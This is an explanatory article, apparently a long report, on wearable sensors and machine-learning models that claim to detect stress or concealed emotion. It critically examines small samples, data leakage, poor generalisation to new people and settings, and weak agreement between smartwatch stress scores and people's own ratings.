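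The patch sticks to the chest and weighs less than 8 grams. A motion sensor and a miniature microphone pick up the movements and sounds of the heart and lungs. Other sensors measure skin temperature, heat flow from blood near the surface, and skin conductance. Science Media Centre Spain's *Researchers study wireless lie detector to diagnose sleep problems in children* lists the seven features the software extracts: heart rate and its variability, the intensity of the heart sounds, breathing rate and its variability, electrodermal activity, and skin temperature.

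Rogers argues that even three or four signals are too few to determine stress reliably, so the team fitted as many sensors as it could. Extra signals can help rule out a loose electrode or a run up the stairs, but they are less helpful for separating fear from excitement because most of them reflect the same autonomic nervous system.

The team tested the patch in several settings and used a different ground truth in each:

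| Test | What the researchers compared the patch with |
|---|---|
| Mock lie-detector interview, seven people | Sensitive questions and a commercial polygraph |
| Understanding speech in noise | Difficulty of the task and pupil size |
| Hand in ice-cold water | The immersion itself |
| Sleep study, 13 small children | A hospital sleep test |
| Emergency training, 16 or 17 paediatric residents | How well each trainee performed |

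In the interview test, the patch closely matched the polygraph. This is good evidence that it measures the body as well as bulkier equipment does, but neither device can identify the cause of a reaction. Pupils widen with mental effort, so the listening test may have tracked concentration rather than stress. People in the ice-water test would have noticed the source of their stress, so that test does not show that a wearable can detect stress they are unaware of.

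The most impressive figures came from the sleep study, in which the patch detected arousals with a sensitivity and specificity of 98.6% each, according to Science Media Centre Spain. In sleep medicine, however, an "arousal" is a brief awakening, not a state of emotional activation. The patch also detected shallow breathing and drops in blood oxygen. It could make sleep tests more comfortable for children, but these results do not show that it can recognise a distressed child.

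Carlos Egea Santaolalla, a sleep specialist who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain, criticises its small samples and its classifier. The classifier labels each new recording by finding the most similar recordings in its training data. He warns that it does not account for the order of events and performs poorly on patients who differ from the original group.

The training sessions come closest to the problem of the office worker. Residents with stronger bodily stress responses tended to perform worse, which Northwestern University takes as a sign that stress may impair decisions. But performing badly may also cause stress, since trainees can become stressed when they see a simulated emergency going wrong. With 16 people, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so an estimate of its size would be very imprecise. The result also doesn't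 show whether any of the trainees were stressed without knowing it. To find out, the researchers would need to look only at those who said they were calm.

### Does the body react before the person notices?

Rogers says that the body sometimes shows signs of stress before the person is aware of it. To test this, researchers need to record when the bodily signal changed in each episode and when the person first noticed feeling stressed. Published accounts of the patch describe no experiment that recorded when the person noticed.

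The claim is plausible in the weak sense that the body can react before a person can describe the feeling. A heart can speed up within a second or two of a shock, and putting a feeling into words takes longer. But a useful device has to do something harder, which is to warn the wearer before they notice the stress. Sweat responses are slow, and software usually needs many heartbeats to measure heart rate variability. By the time it has enough data to distinguish stress from a cough, the wearer may already feel tense. A warning has the best chance of being useful when stress builds over an afternoon, because a delay of a minute matters much less.

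In the best-known experiment to track both bodily reactions and awareness, in 1997, Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues had ten healthy people gamble by choosing cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. The researchers interrupted after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask what participants thought was going on. Participants began to sweat more before choosing from the bad decks while they still could not say that anything was wrong with those decks. They expressed a hunch only around the fiftieth card.

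In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game with more detailed questions and found that people generally knew which decks were better by the time they were choosing well. They did not measure sweating, so they could not show whether it came before that knowledge. Their result suggests that vague questions can make people seem unaware of things they know, which could also happen in a stress study that asked only "How are you?" The original result also concerned knowledge of the decks, so participants might have noticed feeling tense without knowing why.

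In a direct test, researchers would make a task harder so gradually that people became stressed at different times, and ask them at random moments how tense they felt. The researchers would have to set the alarm threshold beforehand, because otherwise they could look back through each recording and find some small change that preceded the report. They would also need people doing an easy version of the task, to count false alarms. Even then, someone who has to rate her tension every few minutes will probably notice it sooner than she would at work.

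### Adding sweat chemistry

Heart rate and sweating respond to so many things that some engineers have turned to cortisol, a hormone the adrenal glands release under stress. *A quantitative, multimodal wearable bioelectronic device for comprehensive stress assessment and sub-classification* describes a wristband from the University of California, Irvine, that measures cortisol in sweat, along with the heart's electrical activity, pulse, skin conductance and skin temperature.

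A weak current drives a drug called carbachol into the skin for five minutes, which makes the wearer sweat without exercising. The sweat fills a tiny chamber in about another five minutes. The chamber contains a polymer that the researchers formed around cortisol molecules, which they then removed to leave cavities of the same shape. Cortisol from the sweat settles into these cavities and obstructs the flow of electrons, so a lower measured current means more cortisol. Applying a voltage for about a minute clears the cavities for the next measurement.

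Fifteen people wore the device. They rested for ten minutes, then went through five kinds of stress for ten minutes each, with recovery periods in between:

- **Cognitive:** a timed maths quiz in one session and, in the other, the Stroop test, in which people name the colour a word is printed in rather than read the word
- **Environmental:** a hand in ice water
- **Emotional:** a clip from a horror film
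- **Psychosocial:** a simulated interview
- **Physical:** running on a treadmill at maximum effort

Each person did everything twice. The researchers then trained a neural network and tested it on people who were not in the training data. It distinguished stress from rest with 93.3% accuracy and identified the type of stress with 91.0% accuracy.

Those scores are high for a subject-independent test, but the labels recorded which task was scheduled, as in the WESAD dataset, not what participants felt. The five tasks also differ in ways that have little to do with feeling. Ice water cools the skin, running shakes the sensors, and an interview makes people talk. The network may therefore have learned to recognise activities. It would be more convincing if the network could distinguish a hostile interview from a friendly one, because the participant would be sitting and talking in both.

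Some of the example recordings also need explaining. One shows average heart rate rising from 89 to 107 beats a minute during a maths quiz but only from 87 to 95 during intense exercise. Running at full effort would normally raise a healthy adult's heart rate above 150. Either the exercise was much gentler than described, or the device missed heartbeats.

Cortisol, too, can rise for reasons other than stress. One participant wore the device for a day, and the reading reached 107 nanomoles per litre during a horror film. It had also reached 105 that morning, when cortisol is normally high. Identifying either reading as stress would require knowing the person's usual level at that hour.

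Cortisol also takes about five minutes to change in sweat, so the researchers shifted the readings by five minutes to line them up with the tasks. That is reasonable when analysing a finished recording, but a live device would have to wait for the change. It could not use cortisol to warn someone of a sudden fright before they noticed it, although cortisol might help confirm that stress had been building for an hour.

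### Small gestures

Fidgeting may also be a sign of unnoticed stress, since people often do it without paying attention. *EmoSense* (Fang, Xing and colleagues, 2023) presents a wearable system that detects microgestures, small movements that may reveal a feeling. The system sends weak electrical signals at many frequencies through a sensor and measures how the response changes as the body moves or touches something. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, identifies the gestures. The system then assigns a stress level based on how often they occur.

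The pilot study recruited 16 people to check whether stress and gesture frequency are related. Even if they are, inferring stress from gestures requires a personal baseline, since some people play with a ring all day and others sit still when they are terrified. Boredom also makes people fidget. Fang and colleagues describe microgestures as more accurate signs of hidden emotion, but showing this would require testing people who say they are calm.

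### Why reports and bodies disagree

Some people seem to habitually report less stress than their bodies show. In 1979, Daniel Weinberger, Gary Schwartz and Richard Davidson studied 40 male students while they completed phrases, some of them sexual or aggressive. The researchers used the term "repressors" for students who had reported little anxiety on one questionnaire but scored high on a second, which measures how strongly people present themselves in a favourable light. The repressors' heart rate, skin responses and forehead muscle tension indicated more stress than those of students who also reported little anxiety but scored low on the second questionnaire.

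To test whether repressors notice their anxiety and lie about it, Nazanin Derakshan and Michael Eysenck convinced people in 1999 that a machine could detect false answers. Repressors still reported low anxiety, which suggests that they believed what they said. But both questionnaires ask what a person is generally like, and someone can sincerely consider himself calm and still notice that he is nervous during a particular task.

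Other people notice that something is happening but cannot identify it. Psychologists call this difficulty alexithymia, and estimates suggest it affects roughly one adult in ten. Someone with alexithymia might describe a tight chest and a bad stomach where another person would describe worry. Researchers disagree about whether the bodies of people with alexithymia react more or less strongly than average, so a strong bodily signal in someone who reports little emotion is not a reliable sign of the condition. The standard questionnaire is also awkward because it asks people to report how well they can report their feelings.

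People in laboratory experiments can notice a feeling without knowing what caused it. In 1994, Arne Öhman and Joaquim Soares showed pictures of snakes and spiders to people who feared one of these animals. Each picture appeared too briefly to recognise and was followed immediately by a masking image. Participants' skin conductance rose more for the animal they feared. They also rated themselves as more aroused and less in control, so they had noticed their unease even though they could not have explained it. The experiment with thirsty participants and masked faces, described earlier, is better evidence for an unnoticed emotion because participants' behaviour changed but their reported mood did not.

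### Is it an emotion if nobody feels it?

Researchers who reserve the word "emotion" for conscious experience would say that a device that detects a repressor's racing heart has not found a hidden feeling, because no such feeling exists. Defenders of unconscious emotion reply that the bodily response can reasonably be called an emotion because it can have the same effects as one, such as changing how much a person drinks.

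This dispute applies only partly to stress, because doctors also use the word for strain on the body, which a person may not feel. Smartwatches seem able to detect some of this strain. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Guan and colleagues in which heart rate and watch stress scores stayed elevated for some time after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. The watches had detected a real change that these people had not noticed, but a wearer who saw the word "stress" on the screen would probably have thought about her job rather than her immune system.

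### What smartwatch stress scores measure

Siepe and colleagues ran one of the largest comparisons of watch scores with people's own ratings. Students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin watch for 85 days and answered short surveys on their phones four times a day. One item read "I feel stressed right now", with answers from 1 to 7. Garmin's algorithm uses heart rate, heart rate variability and activity to calculate a stress score from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged the score over the half hour around each survey.

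They then asked whether a student's watch score was higher when that student felt more stressed than usual. The table gives the results on a standardised scale similar to a correlation.

| What students rated | What the watch measured | Students | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | Stress score | 730 | 0.026 |
| Tiredness | "Body battery", an energy score | 781 | −0.082 |
| How well they slept | Hours of sleep | 709 | 0.26 |

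The association for tiredness is negative because a tired person should have a low battery score. For stress, each extra point on the seven-point scale went with an increase of only half a point out of 100 on the watch. Time of day made a much larger difference, with scores 19 to 23 points higher later in the day than in the morning. If the variables followed bell curves, guessing that a student felt more stressed than usual whenever the watch score was above that student's average would be correct about 51% of the time.

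Students varied widely around the average. The spread estimated by Siepe and colleagues implies that, for roughly a third of students, the watch score tended to fall slightly when they felt more stressed. The result barely changed when the researchers used windows from 15 minutes to four hours, placed before, around or after the survey.

The ratings may be part of the problem. One question cannot cover every meaning of stress, and students' average answer was only 2.4 out of 7, so there was little severe stress to detect. The study had also excluded people with moderate or severe depression. The watch score has problems too. Garmin does not publish its algorithm in enough detail to reproduce it, and about 57% of scores fell into the "no stress" range, with an abrupt break at its upper limit of 25. Siepe and colleagues speculate that Garmin may have designed the score partly to avoid telling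 customers too often that they are stressed.

A watch that detects unnoticed stress might agree only weakly with people's own ratings, but it should still respond to stress they do notice. If the score hardly rises when students say they are stressed, there is little reason to trust a high score when they say they are calm. Siepe and colleagues point out that the score could still contain useful information that the ratings miss. To show this, researchers would have to find that it predicts a later outcome, such as depression, better than the ratings alone do.

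In Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?* (2025), Eiko Fried, who worked on the study, says a faster heartbeat could mean that a person is "afraid or excited, stressed or sexually aroused". A smaller Dutch study, *Are you stressed or just excited?*, supports him. It asked 95 students about their emotions five times a day for 28 days. Garmin's stress score was associated with moderate and strong positive emotions but not with negative ones, and it was lower when students felt calm or relaxed. It may be better described as a measure of not being relaxed. The paper calls the name "Stress Score" incorrect and misleading.

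Van der Mee, one of the researchers, warns in a statement from VU Amsterdam that many people believe a watch that tells them they are stressed, which can worry them or add to their existing stress. She would like legislators to require a more neutral term than "stress". She also doubts that adding sweat sensors will necessarily solve the problem, because researchers know too little about how these signals relate to stress in an individual.

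Other comparisons found somewhat more agreement. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* reports that Rosenbach and colleagues compared a Garmin score with heart rate and heart rate variability, and found that heart rate had the strongest association with self-reported stress while Garmin's score added little. *Can heart rate variability data from the Apple Watch electrocardiogram quantify stress?* (2023) found statistically significant but weak correlations with perceived stress. In a 2026 trial, *Digital Health Monitoring and Intervention Suite for Stress in Frontline Nurses*, nurses reported less stress for a short time after virtual reality training, but their consumer wearables detected only a limited physiological signal.

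### An assistant that speaks first

Some developers want software to act on these signals automatically. *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* (Popa, 2026) describes UbiMyTherapist, a University of Ottawa system that uses heart rate, tone of voice and text to build a "digital twin", a software model of the user, and offers support without waiting for a request. According to *Doctors built an AI stress pal that picks body signals* (Mangalam, 2026), the system is meant to detect changes in emotional state and make mental-health support more personal.

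The goal in Popa's headline, detecting distress "before you ask for help", is more modest than detecting it before the user notices. Many people know they are miserable for months before they tell anyone. An assistant could help them without discovering anything they did not know. Voice and text may be more useful than the watch for this, because a message about not being able to cope gives a reason for the distress as well as a sign of it.

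Finding stress that the user has not noticed would be much harder because it may be rare. Suppose the user is stressed without knowing it in ten of the 200 half-hour periods that the assistant checks. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the assistant would send eight correct prompts and 19 mistaken ones. Some users would learn to ignore the prompts, and others might wonder what was wrong with them.

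Researchers could test whether the sensors contribute anything by sending some users prompts when their signals change and others the same number at random times. The random prompts are needed because a friendly message might help regardless of the user's pulse. If both groups improved equally, the assistant would be useful, but its sensor readings would add no benefit.

### Infants

Newborns cannot tell clinicians whether a sensor is right. Northwestern University says clinicians currently assess them by crying, facial expression, movement and basic vital signs, and that Rogers wants to remove the subjectivity from these assessments. Nurses usually record them on a scale. FLACC, for example, gives up to two points each for the face, legs, activity, cry and how easily the child can be consoled. For premature babies, the Premature Infant Pain Profile combines three facial movements with heart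 rate, blood oxygen, gestational age at birth and whether the baby was asleep.

These scales involve judgement, and so would a sensor, because somebody would have to decide which heart rate counts as distress. Feeding, fever and crying from hunger can also raise heart rate. Skin conductance is an especially doubtful measure in very premature babies, because their sweat glands respond little to stress before about 36 weeks.

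When measures of a newborn's pain disagree, researchers have no report from the baby to settle the matter. In 2010, Rebeccah Slater and colleagues randomly assigned 59 newborns to receive either sugar solution or water before a necessary heel prick. The babies given sugar scored lower on the pain profile, but the prick evoked no less brain activity in them. Sugar may have relieved pain without changing this brain signal, or it may have calmed the babies' faces while they still felt pain. A chest patch would add another measurement but would not show which explanation is right.

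The patch could still be useful if its readings reliably responded to painful procedures, because nurses would then have a reason to check a baby who looked peaceful. None of the tests that Northwestern University describes compared the patch with a pain or distress scale in babies, although pain and distress in babies was the problem the paediatricians had brought to Rogers.

Research is easier with older children because they can answer questions, but it is still at an early stage. In *Digital technologies for non-invasive stress detection, monitoring, and mitigation*, Nasser, Baslyman and Elferik (2026) found 34 studies of people aged 18 or under. The studies caused and measured stress in many ways, often without a standard procedure for children, and few followed children for long in everyday life. Nasser and colleagues also note that younger children and those with developmental differences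 have been studied unevenly.

### Sedated patients

Adults in intensive care are often sedated and have a breathing tube, so they cannot speak and may not respond to questions. Nurses then assess pain with scales such as the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool, which scores facial expression, body movements, muscle tension and how well the patient tolerates the ventilator. The 2018 guidelines of the Society of Critical Care Medicine recommend using vital signs only as a cue for further assessment. Infection, blood loss and heart drugs can change a patient's pulse more than pain does.

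Unlike infants, many sedated adults can later answer questions about their pain. In 2006, Céline Gélinas and colleagues tested the observation tool on 105 patients after heart surgery. They scored patients at several stages of recovery and compared the scores with the patients' own reports once they could answer. Researchers could test a wearable the same way, but they would still have to assume that a signal that tracks pain in an awake patient also does so under sedation, when the drugs themselves slow the heart and alter breathing.

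Behavioural scales do not work when doctors give drugs that paralyse the muscles, because the patient cannot frown or resist the ventilator, however much pain they feel. Heart rate, sweating and electrical activity in the brain are among the few signs left, so clinicians often treat likely pain in advance and make sure the patient is deeply sedated before giving the paralysing drug.

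## Do results from small studies hold for new people and everyday life?

In their review, *Mental Stress Detection Using Physiological Sensors and Artificial Intelligence*, Al Abdi, AlKaabi and colleagues (2026) mention recent models with accuracies above 98%, or fewer than one error in fifty. Some of the highest figures come from testing software on people whose data was also used to train it, so they may not hold for an office worker who buys a stress detector, since both she and her workplace would be new to the software. Kim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Wearable Sensors for Advanced Health Monitoring and Diagnosis*, complain that reviews often repeat headline figures without enough discussion of how many people took part or whether the test involved new ones.

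### Learning the person instead of the stress

Software usually cuts a recording into short windows and labels each one. Researchers train the program on some windows and test it on the rest. If they choose the test windows at random, most will have been recorded within moments of a training window. If a man's skin was at 33.4 degrees during the stressful task, the program can learn that 33.4 degrees means stress, which may be true only of that man on that afternoon.

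This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test data gets into the training. *A Quantitative Comparison of Overlapping and Non-Overlapping Sliding Windows*, a study of physical activity recognition, explains that windows from the same person are not independent because one person's data are more alike than data from different people, and moments close together in time are more alike than distant ones.

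Oliver and Dakshit (2025), in *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection*, measured how much it matters whether a model has trained on data from the person it is tested on. Using WESAD, a 15-person stress dataset, they trained the same kind of neural network in two tests to classify one-second windows as neutral, stress or amusement. One test held out each person in turn, while the other used separate windows from every person for training and testing.

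| Signal | Accuracy, new people | Accuracy, familiar people |
|---|---|---|
| Heart (ECG) | 83.0% | 99.94% |
| Skin conductance | 75.3% | 99.95% |
| Breathing | 69.0% | 99.95% |
| Temperature | 55.0% | 99.93% |

Using temperature, the network recognised an average of 34% of each state's windows in new people, compared with 33% for guessing, but it was almost perfect on people it had trained on. Oliver and Dakshit warn against attributing the whole gap to the network learning how each person responds to stress. WESAD has only one session per person, so the network may also have recognised the session itself. A second session on another day would help separate the two effects.

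Overlapping windows make the problem worse. *Artifact Annotations Partially Substitute for Per-User Calibration* (Chai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used only WESAD's wrist skin conductance, in 60-second windows that started a quarter of a second apart, so neighbouring windows shared 99.6% of their data. The program's unweighted F1 was 0.997 with a random split but 0.579 on held-out people.

Lie detection also becomes less accurate when programs are tested on new people. *Deception Detection from Five-Channel Wearable EEG on LieWaves* reports 99.94% accuracy on windows of brain activity when the same people appeared in the training and test data. For unseen people, the program classified 66.7% of sessions correctly. This figure may be too high, because the researchers used the test sessions' own scores to set the cutoff for calling a session a lie. The area under the curve (AUC), which does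 not depend on the cutoff, was 57.8%. This is the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen lying session higher than a randomly chosen truthful one, and guessing would give 50%.

Test data can still leak into training when researchers hold people out. Liu and Ning (2026), in *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection*, reviewed 22 studies that used skin conductance alone and found leakage in at least four. In one, which reported 100% accuracy, the researchers used everyone's labels to simplify the data before splitting it. In another, which reported 98.6% on WESAD, the researchers used the complete dataset to rescale the data and tune the program before holding out one person at a time.

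However, a high score does not prove leakage. *An interpretable multimodal deep learning model for physiological stress detection* reports 97.3% accuracy on held-out people, with a standard deviation between people of only 0.9 percentage points. That is surprisingly small for signals that differ so much from one body to another, so the result particularly needs repeating elsewhere.

Testing a system on the same people it was trained on can be valid. *A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring* (2026), which deals with blood pressure, argues that whether a split between training and test data counts as leakage depends on the claim. If a watch learns from its owner for a month, the owner's next month is a fair test, but the result wouldn't show how well the watch would work on a stranger at a job interview.

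### Why seven out of seven is weak evidence

The mock lie-detector interview with Northwestern's chest patch had seven participants. Even if a system classified all seven people in such a test correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 59%, the lower end of a conventional 95% interval that extends up to 100%. A system with a 59% success rate has a 2.5% chance of being right seven times in a row (0.59⁷ ≈ 0.025). The lower end would be 78% with 15 out of 15 correct and 96% with 100 out of 100.

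Researchers often have thousands of windows, which makes a small study look large. But if the program misreads one man's naturally fast pulse as stress, it will probably make the same mistake in hundreds of his windows. Statisticians can estimate how many independent observations such data are worth:

effective number = N × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of people, m is the number of windows from each, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two windows from the same person. Every window counts fully when ρ is 0, but extra windows from the same person add no information when ρ is 1.

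Uendes, Antonides and colleagues (2026), in *Electrocardiogram-Based Mental Stress Detection Amid Everyday Activities Using Machine Learning*, cut heart recordings from 127 people into 31,408 windows. Their test group of 26 people would have supplied about 6,400 of these. If ρ, the correlation between windows from the same person, were 0.1, those windows would provide about as much information as 250 independent ones. Cutting the recordings into more windows could not raise that number above 260 (26 divided by 0.1).

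Uendes and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole people when they calculated their uncertainty. Their better model detected 80% of the stress windows, with a 95% interval from 70% to 89%. Treating each window as independent would have given an interval from about 79% to 81%, which is far too narrow.

Chai and colleagues increased their training set from 479 windows to 113,778 without adding anyone to the original 14 people, by starting a new window every quarter of a second instead of every minute. A network first trained to recognise faulty sensor readings did no better on new people, with an F1 of 0.58 instead of 0.59. A network without this preparation improved from 0.38 to 0.50. Part of that gain may have come from longer training, since both networks went through the training set a fixed number of times, however large the set was.

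When a study tests only a few people, the result depends heavily on who they are. *EEG and ECG Wearable Biosensor-Based Affective State Analysis Using Deep Learning* reports 82.3% accuracy on the two WESAD participants used for validation and 65.6% on the three in the final test. Results also vary with the random numbers used in training. *Trustworthy Stress Detection from Wearable Sensor Signals for Preventive Anxiety Monitoring* reports a main score of 86.2 on WESAD, but an average of 81.6 over three sets of random numbers.

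Methods can also become fitted to a dataset across a whole field, even if every team tests its models on people left out of training. When many teams try methods on the same 15 people and publish only the methods that work, those methods will partly suit those 15 people. *Beyond EDA* warns that researchers rely too much on WESAD, whose participants were 12 men and 3 women, mostly young and healthy students. Liu and Ning list 26 public datasets with skin conductance, but the 22 studies they reviewed used only nine of them.

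### From one laboratory to another, and into daily life

Liu and Ning tested how well models work on datasets they weren't trained on. They used five datasets with 95 people in total, covering tasks such as driving, memory tests and simulated office work. They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. On WESAD, a model trained on other WESAD participants scored 0.74, but the same kind of model trained on the other four datasets scored only 0.20. For a dataset of real driving, the score fell much less, from 0.42 to 0.33. WESAD had both the highest score for models trained on the same dataset and the largest drop for models trained on the others.

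Some of these failures come from a misplaced cutoff. A model trained on a memory-task dataset called MAUS ranked WESAD's windows fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83. But it labelled nearly all of them as stress, correctly identifying 95% of the stressful windows and only 3% of the others. Two-thirds of the MAUS windows are labelled stress, compared with fewer than a quarter of WESAD's, and this imbalance may have biased the model towards predicting stress. Moving the cutoff might fix much of this, but that would require labelled data from the new setting.

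In *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing*, Xiao, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested models outside the laboratory. They used a wristband to record 46 healthy people doing calm and stressful tasks, and trained models on data from most of them. They compared ordinary training with their own method, which keeps the parts of a neural network that help across individuals and removes the rest. The table shows balanced accuracy, which gives stress and non-stress equal weight, so guessing scores 50%.

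| Test group | Ordinary training | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Other healthy people, same laboratory tasks | 76.7% | 83.7% |
| Patients before their daily methadone | 65.4% | 71.8% |
| Patients after their daily methadone | 68.8% | 78.2% |
| Nurses at work | 57.0% | 61.8% |
| Two patients in daily life | 51.6% | 72.7% |

The new method did better in every row, but its score still fell by about 22 points on nurses. The result for patients in daily life is higher but comes from only two people. Several things changed at once between the laboratory and the hospital. The nurses walked around, faced other kinds of stress, and supplied the labels themselves, whereas in the laboratory the task determined the label. *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring* adds that laboratories control caffeine, exercise, sleep and medication, which vary in daily life.

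Uendes and colleagues isolated one of these causes by keeping the equipment and laboratory the same and leaving one kind of stressor out of the training. Their models worked for most of the unfamiliar stressors but transferred poorly to the one that involved being judged, in which people learned that they would soon have to sing. A model trained on mental arithmetic may therefore work poorly in a job interview.

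*FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which compared 19 datasets of pulse and skin conductance, did not find a drop from the laboratory to daily life. Models trained on laboratory data reached an F1 of up to 0.76 on data from semi-realistic or everyday settings, but only about 0.5 on other laboratory datasets. Models trained on daily-life data also did better on laboratory data (0.79) than on other daily-life data (0.49). This suggests that "laboratory" and "daily life" are categories too broad to predict whether a model will transfer. But the higher figures are the best results from a larger selection of models, and a buyer would not know in advance which model to pick.

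Programs that read faces have similar difficulties. SAC²-Net's accuracy fell when its training and test clips came from different datasets, and *Apex-Centered Spatio-Temporal Rank Pooling and Gradient Attention for Micro-Expression Recognition* (2025) calls lower scores in such tests "expected". Programs may have trouble even before they try to name an emotion. The program in *AU-LLM* (2025) only had to identify which facial muscles moved in a microexpression, and its average F1 was 0.50 when it was trained on CASME II and tested on SAMM, and 0.53 the other way round.

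### Age, medication and culture

The methadone patients show that a person's body can change within a day. Xiao and colleagues recorded 14 sessions before the daily dose and 15 after it. With ordinary training, a model trained on sessions before the dose scored 74.5% on other sessions before the dose but 62.6% on sessions after it. A model trained on sessions after the dose scored 71.6% on other sessions after the dose and 60.7% on sessions before it. Most patients took part in only one kind of session, so differences between patients may explain some of the gap. Even so, a wristband tuned to its owner in the morning might work less well in the afternoon.

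The evidence on age and sex is hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues found that models predicted whether a feeling was pleasant better when they were trained on one sex and tested on the other (an F1 of about 0.70) than when they were trained and tested on the same sex (about 0.50). The pattern for age was similar. This is surprising, because we would expect a model trained on women to work at least as well on other women as on men. The two sets of tests may have used different kinds of model, which could explain the result. The "old" group also started at 25, so the age comparison is of little use for judging how well the models work on pensioners.

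Culture could affect what upsets people and how they answer questions about it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover culture or health. Until somebody tests a system in another country, there is little reason to assume it will be as accurate there.

### What personal calibration gains and costs

One remedy is to adjust the system to each wearer. Skin conductance of 8 microsiemens may be high for one person and ordinary for another, so software commonly rescales each reading:

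z = (reading − average) / standard deviation

The z-score measures how unusual a reading is, either for people in general or for the wearer, depending on whose average and standard deviation are used. Chai and colleagues found that switching to the wearer's own average and standard deviation raised F1 on WESAD from 0.50 to 0.68 for an ordinary network and from 0.58 to 0.70 for the one trained on faulty readings.

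However, they calculated those figures from the wearer's whole recording, including the part after each prediction, which a device in use would not yet have. Only five of the 50 published WESAD studies they examined stated which data the researchers had used for rescaling, so readers of the others cannot tell whether the score applies to a device on its first day of use. The benefit also varies. On a second dataset, with 26 people, using the wearer's own figures slightly lowered the ordinary network's F1, from 0.51 to 0.49.

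Rescaling can also hide the state the device is meant to find. If a woman is tense all day, her average will reflect that, and her tense readings will look normal for her. The device would need a baseline recorded while she was calm, but a job applicant, for example, is unlikely to be calm while waiting for an interview.

A more demanding kind of calibration retrains the model on labelled data. Liu and Ning took a model trained on four datasets, trained it further on people from a fifth, and tested it on someone else from that fifth dataset. The extra training raised its average score from 0.22 to 0.41, which matched a model trained only on the fifth dataset. This adapts the model to a setting, so it could help an employer who can collect good labels from some staff. Training on the individual may add less. In one study that Liu and Ning review, 40 labelled windows from the new user improved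 accuracy by 3.4 percentage points.

If the wearer provides the labels for calibration and labels her unnoticed stress as calm, calibration will train the device to classify that stress as calm too.

### Predicting the label instead of the emotion

Suppose 20 people watch a frightening clip and 20 watch a dull one, and the frightening clip scares only 14 of its viewers. If the study labels all 20 of them "afraid", a program that identifies the clip every time will score 100%, even though six of the people it labels "afraid" were not. Better sensors and more participants would not correct this, because the error is in the labels used to score the program.

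Kaya, Athanassopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol*, recorded six people during rest, hard cycling, and a stress test with a mock job interview and mental arithmetic. One participant rated their stress at 6 out of 10 for the rest day and 4 for the stress test. The researchers suggest that something else may have been bothering that person on the rest day, but they still labelled the first session "rest" and the second "psychological stress".

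A model can also predict a task label from something other than emotion. In Oliver and Dakshit's test on new people, a model using a single axis of the chest motion sensor identified the state with 80% accuracy, better than one using skin conductance. The model may have been detecting posture, much as the cortisol wristband may have learned to recognise activities.

Researchers can also redefine the target by relabeling existing recordings. *Detection and Classification of Physiological Activation States Through Biosignal Analysis* combines WESAD's stress and amusement periods into one class called "activation". The name is sensible for what the two have in common, but a program that learns this label isn't trained to distinguish a laughing person from a frightened one.

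Singh and colleagues tested how well models trained on one kind of label work on another. Models trained on labels based on the task or clip people were given reached an F1 of at most 0.63 on datasets where people reported their own feelings. They reached 0.87 on labels from expert observers, but those labels came from a single dataset of 38 people in online job interviews, and that dataset may just be easy to classify.

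Self-reports need checking as well. *Measuring Perceived Stress in Healthy Adults in Daily Life* finds that many studies of daily life use new questions that nobody has properly tested.

### The case for starting small

Kaya and colleagues reasonably defend their six-person study as a proof of concept. Each participant came in on three separate days, gave five saliva samples per session and supplied about four and a half hours of recordings. Comparing people with themselves removes many of the differences between individuals. Putting hundreds of people through a stressful interview before checking that the sensors work would also be wasteful and hard to justify to an ethics committee.

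Small studies can also expose a problem early. With wearable sensors alone, the program recognised only 50% of the psychological stress and mistook the rest for resting. Adding cortisol raised the figure to 83%. But the reported percentages imply only one ten-minute window of psychological stress per person, so the improvement was from three of six people to five. The 95% interval for five out of six runs from 36% to almost 100%. This result is a good reason to run the larger study with cortisol that Kaya and colleagues ask for, but it is too uncertain to support a claim that a cortisol sensor is 83% accurate.

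### A study that could settle the question

Uendes and colleagues analysed a harder test, in which 127 participants stood, walked, washed dishes and vacuumed as well as resting and doing stressful tasks. The added activities are active controls, meaning that they affect the body for reasons other than stress. The better model had an AUC of 0.74 with these activities included, compared with 0.77 when it only had to distinguish stress from sitting still. At the chosen cutoff, it wrongly reported stress in 21% of the time windows when people were standing and 58% of those when they were walking or doing housework. The model used only the heart signal, so adding a motion sensor might well reduce these errors.

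To settle a commercial claim, such as that a wristband detects stress in office workers, researchers would first publish a plan (a preregistration) that fixed the model, the cutoff, the analysis and the score that counts as success before anyone collected the test data. A team without a financial interest would then try the wristband on new people in several workplaces. Any personal calibration could use only data recorded before the test, and the report would state how long calibration took.

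Each control would rule out a particular rival explanation:

| Control condition | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Climbing stairs | Physical effort |
| A hard puzzle with no audience or time limit | Concentration |
| A friendly conversation | Talking |
| A game with a prize | Pleasant excitement |

Researchers would assign the conditions at random and also collect private reports of what people felt. They would publish results using both the assigned conditions and the private reports as labels, since the two will sometimes disagree. A claim about concealed emotion would also require the comparison group described earlier, who keep a blank face with nothing to hide.

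How many people a study needs depends on how precise its estimates have to be. If the true sensitivity is about 80% and each person counts once, measuring it to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 people who are actually stressed, and to within 5 points about 250. Measuring the false-positive rate takes a similar number of people in each control condition, although the same volunteers could take part in several.

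## What happens when hidden states are inferred in security, work and courts?

Studies of lying usually recruit about as many liars as truth-tellers, but at an airport almost nobody is planning an attack. The base rate is how common a state is among the people being assessed. When the base rate is very low, most of the alarms are false, even with a fairly good test.

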